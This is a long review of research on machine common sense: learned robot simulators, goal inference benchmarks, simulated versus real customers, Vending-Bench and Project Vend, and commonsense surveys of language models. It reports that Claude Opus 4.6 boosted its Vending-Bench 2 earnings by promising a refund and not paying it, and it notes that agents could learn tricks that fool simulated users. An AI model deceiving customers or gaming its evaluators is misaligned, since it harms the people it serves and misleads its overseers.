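Faulty physics also affects test scores. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a program that looks for impossible contacts, such as an object that shoots away because the simulator let it overlap with another. On a test called RoboLab, the program flagged 20.7% of the attempts by π0.5, a widely used robot policy. The policy's reported success rate was 28.1%. It would have been 23.8% if all the flagged attempts had failed and 44.4% if they had all succeeded. After people checked a sample of the flagged attempts, the likely range narrowed to 26.8–32.6%. That range is narrow enough to tell a good policy from a bad one, but not to separate two similar ones.

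### Testing robots in learned simulators

Learned simulators such as Genie can show cloth, liquids and clutter without anyone having programmed them. Since 2025, several laboratories have compared these simulators' predictions with what real robots do.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's video generator Veo to show what four cameras on a two-armed robot would see. The robot's policy chooses actions based on the generated images, and Veo generates the next images from those actions. They compared eight versions of the policy on five tasks, with more than 1,600 real trials, and report that Veo ranked the versions accurately. When they edited the scenes, Veo correctly predicted that an unfamiliar soft toy on the table would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to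 pick up the most. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real performance for the best policy was 0.86, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking error, was 0.06.

NVIDIA's model DreamDojo learned from about 44,700 hours of video, nearly all filmed from the point of view of the person working. The videos had no recorded actions, so a separate network summarised the movement between frames, much as in the first Genie. The developers then trained the model further on recordings from the robot it was to simulate. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested it on a robot that packs fruit into a bag and got a correlation of 0.995.

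| Study | What the learned simulator had to predict | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | One policy under several changes to the scene | 0.86 |
| Gao and colleagues | Versions of one policy from different stages of training, on one task | 0.995 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) | Six policies, with 90 attempts each | 0.983 |
| *Physical Canvas* (2026) | Three policies on four tasks | 0.885 on average |

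The highest figures come from easier tests. DreamDojo was tested in only 20 scenes, comparing early versions of a policy with later ones, which may differ a lot. The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* received each policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to the model's mistakes. The *Physical Canvas* model simulates touch as well as vision. Its correlation was only 0.602 until the developers also trained it on the physical state of the scene, which suggests that a model needs more than convincing pictures to reach a high correlation.

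Predicted success rates are often biased even when the ranking of policies is right. DreamDojo's were often too high, and Gao and colleagues say it has trouble generating subtle failures. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both models it tested also made tasks too easy, though it used only five real attempts for each policy and task. A likely reason is that most robot recordings show experts succeeding. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that showed a robot completing its task after a failed grasp. Further training on what happens after different actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, though a physics simulator, not a real robot, supplied the correct answers. Veo's success rates were too low, so engineers cannot correct the bias by simply subtracting a fixed amount.

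A simulator that is accurate on one task may not be accurate on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares six learned simulators with a real humanoid that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The most accurate simulator varied with the task, and with whether it had to predict how the robot failed or at what stage. Each Veo test also lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something. Learned simulators are already useful for deciding which policies to try on a real robot, but they cannot replace those trials.

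### Training robots in learned simulators

There is less evidence that robots can learn in such simulators than that engineers can test them there. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of NVIDIA models that can both generate video and control robots. But the Cosmos 3 policy that Tang and colleagues used for comparison was trained on DROID, a collection of recordings of real robots, so any success it has is better evidence for learning from real-world data than for learning in simulation.

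Gao and colleagues used DreamDojo for planning instead. Five versions of the fruit-packing policy each suggested what to do next, DreamDojo predicted the results, and another network picked the most promising suggestion for the real robot. This nearly doubled the success rate compared with picking suggestions at random. In the group of policies that differed most, the success rate was also 17% higher than that of the best single version.

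World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes the strongest claims. The company's system records a real robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of a task, and reconstructs them as a simulation. It then varies the objects, clutter, physics and camera angles to produce thousands of practice worlds. The company, which is assessing its own product, says that policies trained entirely in these worlds work directly on several kinds of real robot, and that simulated tests predict which policies will do better. The approach still needs real recordings of each task to build the simulation, even if the policy trains only on simulated data.

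### Skill and understanding

A skill can transfer to the real world without the understanding it seems to show. The robot Cassie learned how to move its legs when a load, such as sloshing liquid, pulled it off balance. DARPA said it had learned "commonsense behaviors", but nothing in the experiment suggests that Cassie would expect a tipped bucket to spill or the floor to be wet afterwards. A person who knows these things can use that knowledge in a new task, such as deciding where to put the bucket down.

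Changing the task but not the scene can help separate a robot's physical skills from its ability to follow instructions. Tang and colleagues cite such a test for π0.5, which had learned the LIBERO tasks from demonstrations. Given new instructions in familiar simulated scenes, it succeeded only 0.75% of the time, while their own model succeeded 57.4% of the time. The policy that Choromanski and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it went for a banana, an object from its training. It could still reach and grasp, but it did not reliably use those skills to do what the person wanted.

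Tang and colleagues' model did better at this, and it could also choose a suitable reagent to test whether a solution was alkaline, a task they say was unlike anything in its robot training. The information about reagents must therefore have come from its earlier training on text and images, and the model learned to use it with an arm by practicing in simulation.

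## Whether simulated people can teach social common sense

A household robot has to deal with people as well as objects. It should not vacuum beside a sleeping baby, and it should notice that a visitor who has put her coat on is about to leave. If machines are to learn this in simulation, as some have learned to walk, the simulation must include simulated people.

People are much harder to simulate than cups. Programmers can write equations for a falling cup and correct them by measuring a real one, but there are no agreed equations for a guest who wants to go home. People also act on beliefs that an observer cannot see. A man who opens an empty cupboard may be looking for biscuits that his son has already eaten, and a simulation that leaves out his mistaken belief gives him no reason to open it. Norms also vary from place to place. The tip that a New York waiter counts on may embarrass one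 in Tokyo. Unlike cups, people also react to the machine itself. Pedestrians who notice that driverless cars always stop may begin to walk out in front of them, and recordings made before the cars arrived would not show this change.

### From actions back to goals

People understand each other well enough without equations, and one influential account of how they do it is *inverse planning*. A planner starts with a goal and works out an efficient way to reach it. An observer does the reverse, and asks which goal would make the observed actions efficient. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

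P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The probability of a goal, given the actions, is proportional to how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way, multiplied by how likely the goal was beforehand.

Suppose your flatmate comes into the kitchen. The kettle is on the left, the biscuit tin is on the right, and a table stands in between. He usually wants biscuits, so you start with a probability of 2/3 for biscuits and 1/3 for tea. He then walks round the left side of the table. Someone who wanted tea would go that way 80% of the time, but someone who wanted biscuits would do so only 10% of the time, because it is a detour. The probability that he wants tea is now

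(0.8 × 1/3) / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3) = 0.8.

If a large dog is asleep on the right side of the table, people who want biscuits will also go left 80% of the time. The same calculation then gives 1/3, the probability you started with, so his route is no evidence of what he wants. To infer what he wants, you have to know how dogs and tables affect a person's path, so intuitive psychology depends on intuitive physics.

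The same reasoning can show how much someone wants something. In a 2017 experiment by Shari Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke, ten-month-olds watched a cartoon character jump a low wall to reach one target but refuse to jump a medium wall for it. The character jumped the medium wall to reach a second target but refused a high one. If the three jumps take 1, 3 and 5 units of effort, the first target is worth between 1 and 3 units to the character and the second between 3 and 5. The infants expected the character to choose the second target when it could have either. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) reproduces this result with a program that combines planning with a simple physics engine.

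Inverse planning works less well on people who are drunk, lost or showing off. A modeller can allow for mistakes and false beliefs, but each allowance adds more explanations for the program to compare.

### Two tests from infant research

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, turned four infant experiments into a test for machines, with funding from DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme. Each trial first shows how an agent (a ball, cone or cube) behaves, then shows it in a new situation, where it does something either expected or surprising. As in the drawbridge experiment, a machine is right if it gives the surprising video the higher surprise score. An observer with ordinary intuitive psychology should expect the following:

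1. An agent that prefers one of two objects will still go to it when the objects change places.
2. An agent that used to jump over a wall will take the direct route when the wall has gone.
3. If an agent jumps while it is behind a screen, there is something behind the screen to jump over.
4. An agent will choose the object for which it has accepted more effort.

Shu and colleagues compared two programs, ToMnet-G and BIPaCK. ToMnet-G is a neural network that learned from the training videos to predict an agent's path. BIPaCK uses inverse planning with a physics engine and needs the videos only to adjust its settings.

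| | People | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on every kind of trial | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| One type of trial left out of training | | 65% | 94% |
| One of the four scenarios left out of training | | 71% | 94% |

The network seemed to perform as well as people until it was tested on something new. When Shu and colleagues trained it without the trials in which an agent passes through a wall, it rated that impossible route as less surprising than a possible one in 95% of pairs. It had also learned a shortcut. In some trials the agent always moved away from the harder obstacle, so the network could predict the path without working out what the agent wanted.

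However, BIPaCK had a considerable advantage because it assumes that agents take efficient routes to objects, and the researchers had scripted the agents to do so. Both programs also received the exact position of everything from the simulator. The comparison is good evidence that a correct assumption about agents helps with new situations, but it doesn't show whether people plan efficiently.

The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) uses simpler animations, in which shapes move around a grid. Networks train on a fixed set of simple episodes and then have to combine what they learned. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues gave six BIB tasks to three neural networks and, in 288 sessions, to 11-month-old infants.

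The infants showed statistically significant surprise in the predicted direction on only two tasks. They looked longer when an agent that had always gone to one object went to the other after the objects had swapped places, though this result only just reached significance. They also looked longer when an agent that had taken efficient routes made a pointless detour. On the other tasks they showed no clear preference, which had been predicted for only one of them. A machine with full marks on the benchmark would therefore do some things that 11-month-olds do not visibly do.

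The networks got the first task backwards, predicting that the agent would return to the same place whatever object was there. They failed to predict the pointless detour, which had also surprised the infants, but probably for a different reason. When an agent had wandered from the start, the networks predicted that it would keep wandering, while the infants, if anything, expected it to take the direct route. The networks seem to have learned to predict repeated movements instead of learning, as the infants seem to have, that agents want things.

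In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold later found that a video transformer matched the infants more closely than earlier networks had, though it still made errors of a different kind.

### Newer models

Language models have had mixed success at inferring goals. In 2023, *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* compared them with people on written puzzles. GPT-4's answers correlated moderately with people's. GPT-3.5's correlated negatively on puzzles with the stated rule that a key opens only doors of a different colour, apparently because the model assumed that keys open doors of the same colour.

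Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, used 500 animations in which two shapes of different strengths move around a room, push objects, and may help, obstruct or ignore each other. People picked the correct goal for a shape from 36 possibilities 78% of the time, and identified the relationship between the shapes 89% of the time. A program called SIMPLE proposes goals, relationships and strengths, simulates what would follow, and favours the proposals that match the animation. The probabilities it gave to goals correlated with people's answers at 0.82. All the alternatives scored below 0.6, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of inverse planning without the physics.

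The hardest scenes were those in which both shapes wanted to move the same object to different places. One network, trained on the animations, never identified this relationship as hostile. Two shapes that pull one object in opposite directions move together, much as they would if they were carrying it. SIMPLE also had trouble with these scenes, identifying 59% of goals correctly, compared with 76% for people. It also needs many simulations for each video, so it can't be exactly how people recognise a quarrel at a glance. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well out of date, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

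Social common sense requires both working out what somebody wants and acting on it. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put 13 models, 11 of which can process images, into scenes where two agents cooperate or compete. The agents can talk, move, look at things and change their expression. Most models could not produce gestures and glances that pointed consistently in one direction, and the models did not interpret or respond to signals when they were present. Instructing a model to consider what the other agent was thinking made no reliable difference.

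### Growing up among other learners

If nobody can write rules for how people behave, agents might learn social behaviour from each other, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to build forts. DeepMind's Melting Pot, released in 2021, is a set of small simulated worlds for studying this. In one of them, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning the river, but each agent has more incentive to pick apples. After a group of agents has trained together, the researchers place some of them among agents they have never met and measure how well they do. These tests revealed weaknesses that did not show in training, because some agents had learned to get along only with their own group.

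This happens partly because groups form conventions. For example, agents that meet in a corridor might each score a point if both keep to the same side. If a share *p* of them keep left, an agent that keeps left scores *p* on average and one that keeps right scores 1 − *p*. When *p* happens to be 0.55, keeping left scores slightly higher, so more agents learn to do it, which widens the advantage. Eventually everyone keeps left. Another group might start at 0.45 and end up keeping right. Agents from the two groups then fail to score when they meet, although each always scores within its own group.

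In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues trained agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents scored about 24 points out of 25 with partners from their own training run but fewer than 3 with partners from other runs, because the agents in each run had developed their own code for the hints. Language models also form conventions. In 2025 Ariel Ashery and colleagues reported that when language-model agents were paired at random and rewarded for choosing the same name for something, the whole group settled on one name without anyone organising it.

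A robot trained in such a group might learn that groups have conventions, which is valuable common sense, but the conventions themselves could be useless in a real household. One remedy, similar to domain randomisation, is to vary the training partners instead of the simulator. In a 2021 study, DeepMind trained an agent to play a cooperative cooking game with many different partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. It worked better with real people than agents trained only with copies of themselves did. But varied partners help only if real people behave like some of them, and people can be difficult to work with in far more ways in a real kitchen than in a cooking game.

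### Language models in the role of people

Language models have read a great deal about people, so researchers now use them to play people in simulations. The best-known example is the *generative agents* of Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google, who in 2023 put 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character works like this:

1. A program writes down everything the character notices.
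2. When the character has to act, the program retrieves the notes that are most recent, important and relevant.
3. From time to time, a language model draws general conclusions from the notes, such as that a neighbour is devoted to his research, and adds them to the record.
4. The model uses all this to plan the character's day, and changes the plan when something happens.

The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party but didn't script any invitations or gossip. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 characters had heard about the party, and 5 of the 12 who were invited came.

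The characters' mistakes were mostly failures of common sense. Some walked into shops after closing time. Others entered an occupied dormitory bathroom because they assumed it had room for several people, as dormitory bathrooms usually do. The characters were also too formal and agreeable. A wife spoke stiffly to her husband, and the party's host accepted almost every suggestion for it. Human judges found the characters' answers more believable than answers that people were paid to write for them. But being believable is a low standard for teaching common sense, and nobody compared the simulated town with a real one.

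Also in 2023, Ruibo Liu and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on simulated social interaction. In their simulated society, an agent drafted an answer to a question, its neighbours criticised the draft, and the agent revised it. Other agents then rated the versions. From about 169,000 of these records, the model learned to prefer the higher-rated answers. It matched or beat models trained in more usual ways on several tests of helpfulness and moral judgement. However, the neighbours and raters were language models too, so it learned to prefer answers that other models rate highly.

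### Simulated customers and real ones

The best measurements of how simulated people differ from real ones come from customer service. In τ-bench, a test from 2024, an AI agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop, such as changing a flight, while a language model plays the customer. The agent passes if the company's database ends up exactly as it should. Researchers can also run the test with real people as the customers, which lets them measure social simulation's version of the sim-to-real gap.

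Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They compared these people with 31 simulated customers, using the same agent for both. They scored similarity on each habit by dividing twice the smaller rate by the sum of both rates, so identical rates give 100%. The table gives this score for four of their measurements for GPT-4o.

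| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67% |
| try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61% |

Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a real customer might say only that she needs help with a return. When something goes wrong, real people complain that it is ridiculous, while simulated ones politely suggest an alternative.

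All of this makes the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, success rates and customer ratings into one index of how closely simulated customers resemble real people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Except among OpenAI's GPT models, more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

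Simulated customers were also poor judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness more than half the scale higher than people did. The automatic database check often disagreed with people too. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or partial successes. Some of these people may have missed real errors because they could not see the database. Even so, an agent that learned only from the check would often get a reward for a conversation that left the customer dissatisfied.

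The participants were role-playing, and someone who has really lost a suitcase may be less patient, which would make the real gap larger. The participants also came from a single, mostly English-speaking American group, which another study suggests is a serious limitation.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% with those who speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Success rates with simulated customers were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. So a company that tested its agent only on simulated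 customers would overlook the people it served worst. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated customers made the hardest tasks look harder than they are. The agent never succeeded at these tasks with a simulated customer, but succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. Part of this difference is probably a statistical artefact. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it five times out of five, and an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task will fail all five attempts about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The agent would probably have done better with the same simulated customers if the tasks had been run again. The artefact cannot explain the gap between dialects, because every group had the same tasks.

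The choice of simulator also affects the results. The same agent's success rate across all the shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between tests could mistake that difference for an improvement in the agent.

### A simulated shop and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has tried a similar business in simulation and in reality. In its Vending-Bench, from February 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, but the customers are simulated only by an equation that calculates sales from factors such as price, weather and the day of the week. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock, compared with $844 for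 the one person who tried. But it was erratic, and in one run it mistook the daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

A month later Anthropic and Andon Labs let a slightly newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this experiment, Project Vend, customers could talk to the model. Employees persuaded it to give discounts and to stock tungsten cubes, which it sold at a loss. It passed up $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and the shop lost money overall. The model once claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

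The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Newer models ran the shop with better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price, and the shop mostly made a profit. Customers could still talk the AI into bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead until an employee pointed out that such contracts have been illegal in the United States since 1958. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who had their own machine that winter, persuaded the AI to give away its stock, and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

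Meanwhile, scores in simulation kept rising. Vending-Bench 2, released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who overcharge and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average. It did so partly by promising a customer a refund and then not paying it, and a simulated customer has no way to sue.

The simulated and real shops differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, and the real shop's customers, the staff of an AI company, were unusually keen to outwit a vending machine. Still, the real shop's worst problem was customers who argued, and the first simulation could not have revealed it because it used an equation to model customers. Engineers can add arguing customers once they have found out how real ones behave, much as they correct a simulated robot's friction after measuring the real robot.

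### Models that learn about people from models

A machine that learns from simulated people learns another model's idea of people, including its mistakes. If simulated customers always give their order number and never lose their temper, an agent has no need to learn to ask for the number and gets no practice with angry customers. It could also learn tricks that work only on simulated customers, a social equivalent of box surfing.

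The usual reply is that developers can correct the simulated people with data from real ones, and there is some evidence for this. In 2019 Micah Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing a cooperative cooking game, trained a network to imitate them, and let an agent practise with the imitation. The agent then worked better with real people than agents that had practised with each other. In 2024 Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as they repeated those answers two weeks later. It was less accurate at predicting how they would share money in economic games, which matters because social common sense is more about what people do than how they answer surveys.

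Zhou and colleagues had less success with simulated customers. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave more like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below most of the general-purpose models. At least three of them were small, and they had trouble following their role instructions, so this is weak evidence against training on human data. Describing the differences to GPT-5-mini and telling it to behave more like a person made some habits more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhou and colleagues recommend improving a simulator on one set of human conversations and testing it on another, with different people and tasks. As a cheaper check for everyday use, they suggest comparing agents on simulated customers and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

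Correction with human data therefore seems workable for a narrow job such as returning a parcel, where a few hundred conversations cover most of what happens. A household has many more kinds of situation, and hardly anyone records them. The data also go out of date as people learn how the machine responds. Anthropic's employees began asking for discounted tungsten cubes after they learned that the AI running the shop would agree, so a simulation based on their first week would have missed those requests.

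## How machine common sense differs from human common sense today

Common sense is supposed to be what nearly everybody knows, but until recently hardly anyone had measured how much of it people share. A comparison with machines has to start with that measurement, because a machine can only be scored against people on questions whose answers people agree on.

### How far people agree

In 2024, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania published a way to measure common sense. They collected 4,407 claims, ranging from "Plants cannot survive without light" to "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and asked 2,046 people to rate 50 each. For each claim, people said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

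A person's *consensus* score is the share of claims on which they side with the majority. Their *awareness* score is the share on which they correctly predict what the majority thinks. The two combine into *commonsensicality*:

√(consensus × awareness).

Someone who agrees with the majority on 40 of 50 claims and correctly predicts the majority view on 35 scores √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75. Predicting the majority view matters because people can rely on shared knowledge only if they know that others share it.

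The collective measure, *pq common sense*, describes a fraction *p* of people who all agree on a fraction *q* of the claims. Nobody could rate all 4,407 claims, so Whiting and Watts trained a model to predict the missing answers before they searched for such groups. According to *Commonsensicality*, a summary from Watts's laboratory, CSSLab, most of the groups either had few people or agreed on few claims.

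Low agreement across a long list of claims is less alarming than it sounds, because agreement on each claim can still be high. If 90% of people accept each of 20 claims, and their doubts are unrelated, about 12% (0.9²⁰) accept all 20.

People agreed most on plain facts about the physical world and less on opinions, proverbs and social life. Race and political leaning made surprisingly little difference. The study drew its claims from collections of things people had thought worth writing down, which leaves out much of the most basic common sense, such as that a cup stays in the cupboard when the door closes. It therefore probably understates how much physical common sense people share, but it gives good reason to doubt that many social questions have one right answer.

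### Language models on the same questionnaire

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 language models the same two questions about every claim. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The best, Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Most of these models are now old, but the study included GPT-5, which did no better than some far smaller models.

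The comparison favored people because answers were scored against the majority view among people, though Nguyen and colleagues report similar results from a calculation meant to correct for this. A bigger problem is that a low score often reflects a disagreement about a proverb. Claude 3 Opus, for example, rejected the claim about showing up, as nearly half of the people did, and correctly predicted that most people would accept it. Almost all the models scored much better on facts and on the physical world. The results are therefore weak evidence that language models lack everyday knowledge, and better evidence that a capable model can hold different opinions from the average survey respondent.

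### Why passing the older tests settled little

Most tests of machine common sense assume that each question has one right answer. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the *Winograd schema challenge*, which uses sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to work out what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so counting which words often appear together was not supposed to help.

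By 2020 the best programs were getting about 90% of Winograd schemas right. These schemas test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. But Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word association was enough to solve about one in seven. For example, if a tree has crashed through the roof and I have to get it repaired, "it" is probably the roof, because people repair roofs and not trees. OpenAI also reported that 132 of the 273 schemas were in the text it used to train GPT-3, although GPT-3 did only slightly worse on the others.

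HellaSwag, a test from 2019, involves choosing the most likely continuation of a short description. The wrong endings were written by a program and selected because they fooled the models of the day. People scored 95.6% and the best model under 48%. GPT-4 reached 95.3% in 2023. But when Pavel Chizhov and colleagues removed the descriptions in 2025, models still chose the same ending as before more than 65% of the time. Many items also had bad grammar or more than one sensible ending. Flawed items are common in other tests too. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of a test's official answers.

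The models that passed may well have had some common sense, but these scores could not show how much.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a newer test of reasoning about space, time and social situations, with some trick questions. It has 213 questions with six options each, and every model answers each question five times (Epoch AI, *SimpleBench*).

| | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 41.7% |
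| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 79.6% |
| Claude Fable (June 2026) | 81.9% |
| Nine people | 83.7% |

The scores up to 2025 come from the SimpleBench leaderboard. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, lists both 2026 scores. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September, above the human score, but marks the result as unverified.

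SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* still presents the test as one that people win, but the margin between people and the best models is too small to support that. The nine people tested answered 25 questions each, and with only 225 answers in total, chance alone could move their score by about 5 percentage points either way. On this test, the best models and ordinary people are now about level. The standard prompt does give the models some help by telling them to pick "the most realistic answer", a hint that people rarely include when they ask a chatbot for advice.

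### Walk or drive?

In February 2026, a man called Kévin asked on the social network Mastodon whether you should walk or drive to get your car washed if the nearest car wash is only 50 metres away. You should drive, because the car has to be there, but Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking when he asked them, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

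*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) tested each model on the question ten times. Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to such models. Five models were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Thirty-three were wrong every time, including GPT-5.2 and every other Claude model tested. The other 15 gave both right and wrong answers, with GPT-5 right seven times and Kimi K2.5 right five times.

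A single trial would have been misleading. Perplexity's Sonar was right when Wunderlich first asked, then wrong ten times in a row. In its first answer, it justified driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them pollutes more than the car does. Even ten trials leave some doubt, because a model that is right 80% of the time will get all ten right in about one of every nine sets.

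A polling company also asked 10,000 people the question, and only 71.5% chose to drive. Some of the others were probably clicking quickly, but people clearly make this mistake too.

A model's answer also depends on the other text in its prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when it received a short set of instructions for structured reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a commercial product's long prompt, it answered correctly in 0% to 30% of trials.

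### Taking the requirement away

A model may also answer "drive" because it tends to choose driving whether or not the car is needed. To check for this, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared questions in which a hidden requirement applies with questions in which it doesn't. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

They first measured how strongly seven freely available models leaned towards walking at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The score is

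*s* = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is above zero when the model prefers to walk. For a trip to a coffee shop, *s* should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should stay below zero at every distance, because no distance is short enough to leave the car behind. In all seven models it fell with distance instead, much as it did for coffee, only from a lower starting point. The need for the car counted as one more reason to drive, and a short enough distance could outweigh it. Six of the models changed to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

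The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but because its preference for walking was weak to begin with, not because it treated the car as essential. It only weakly favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away (*s* = 0.9). The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5, which gives −1.6, or odds of about five to one for driving. In Wunderlich's trials, the same model chose driving one time in ten.

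Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, where the two questions in each pair differ by only a few words. One pair changes "couch" to "lamp", which, unlike a couch, is light enough to carry. Each question offers an easy option and a more demanding one, such as driving. If a model picks the demanding option with probability *p*₁ when it is necessary and *p*₂ when it isn't, its *selectivity* is *p*₁ − *p*₂, so a model that always picks driving scores zero.

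| | Demanding option when necessary | Demanding option when unnecessary | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Nine of the ten models tested were less selective than people, although the human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which their raters mostly agreed. The stronger models rarely missed a requirement but often applied one that wasn't there, and an ordinary test would not have revealed this second error. Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first if only the questions with a requirement had counted, but it ranked fourth on selectivity.

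The models still made many mistakes when an object had to be brought along, such as the car to the car wash. They chose correctly 73% of the time in these cases, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

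*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents another set of 1,145 questions about plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under the sea, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The questions include numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not supply the plan.

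Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed less than 30%. Wu and colleagues rewrote questions until a strong model failed them and kept those versions, so these results don't measure everyday error rates. In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the plan anyway, more often than it passed. Models were also more likely to fail questions that contained more numbers.

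When Wu and colleagues later tested models on the missing fact alone, without the task, the models usually answered correctly. They report that simple changes to the prompt closed much of the gap. That second result calls for caution because every question in their test contains an impossible plan, so a prompt that makes a model more likely to object to any plan will raise its score. Li and colleagues tried three such prompts on four models and found that only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. Prompting GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions made it report requirements in more of the questions that had none.

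### Passing the butter

All of these tests use text. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025) tested household judgement with a real robot, a small wheeled base with a camera and no arms. Ordinary software steered the robot, while a language model processed photographs and a map, sent messages to people, and decided where the robot should go. For comparison, three people who didn't know the building or the tasks beforehand operated the robot through the same controls.

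| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
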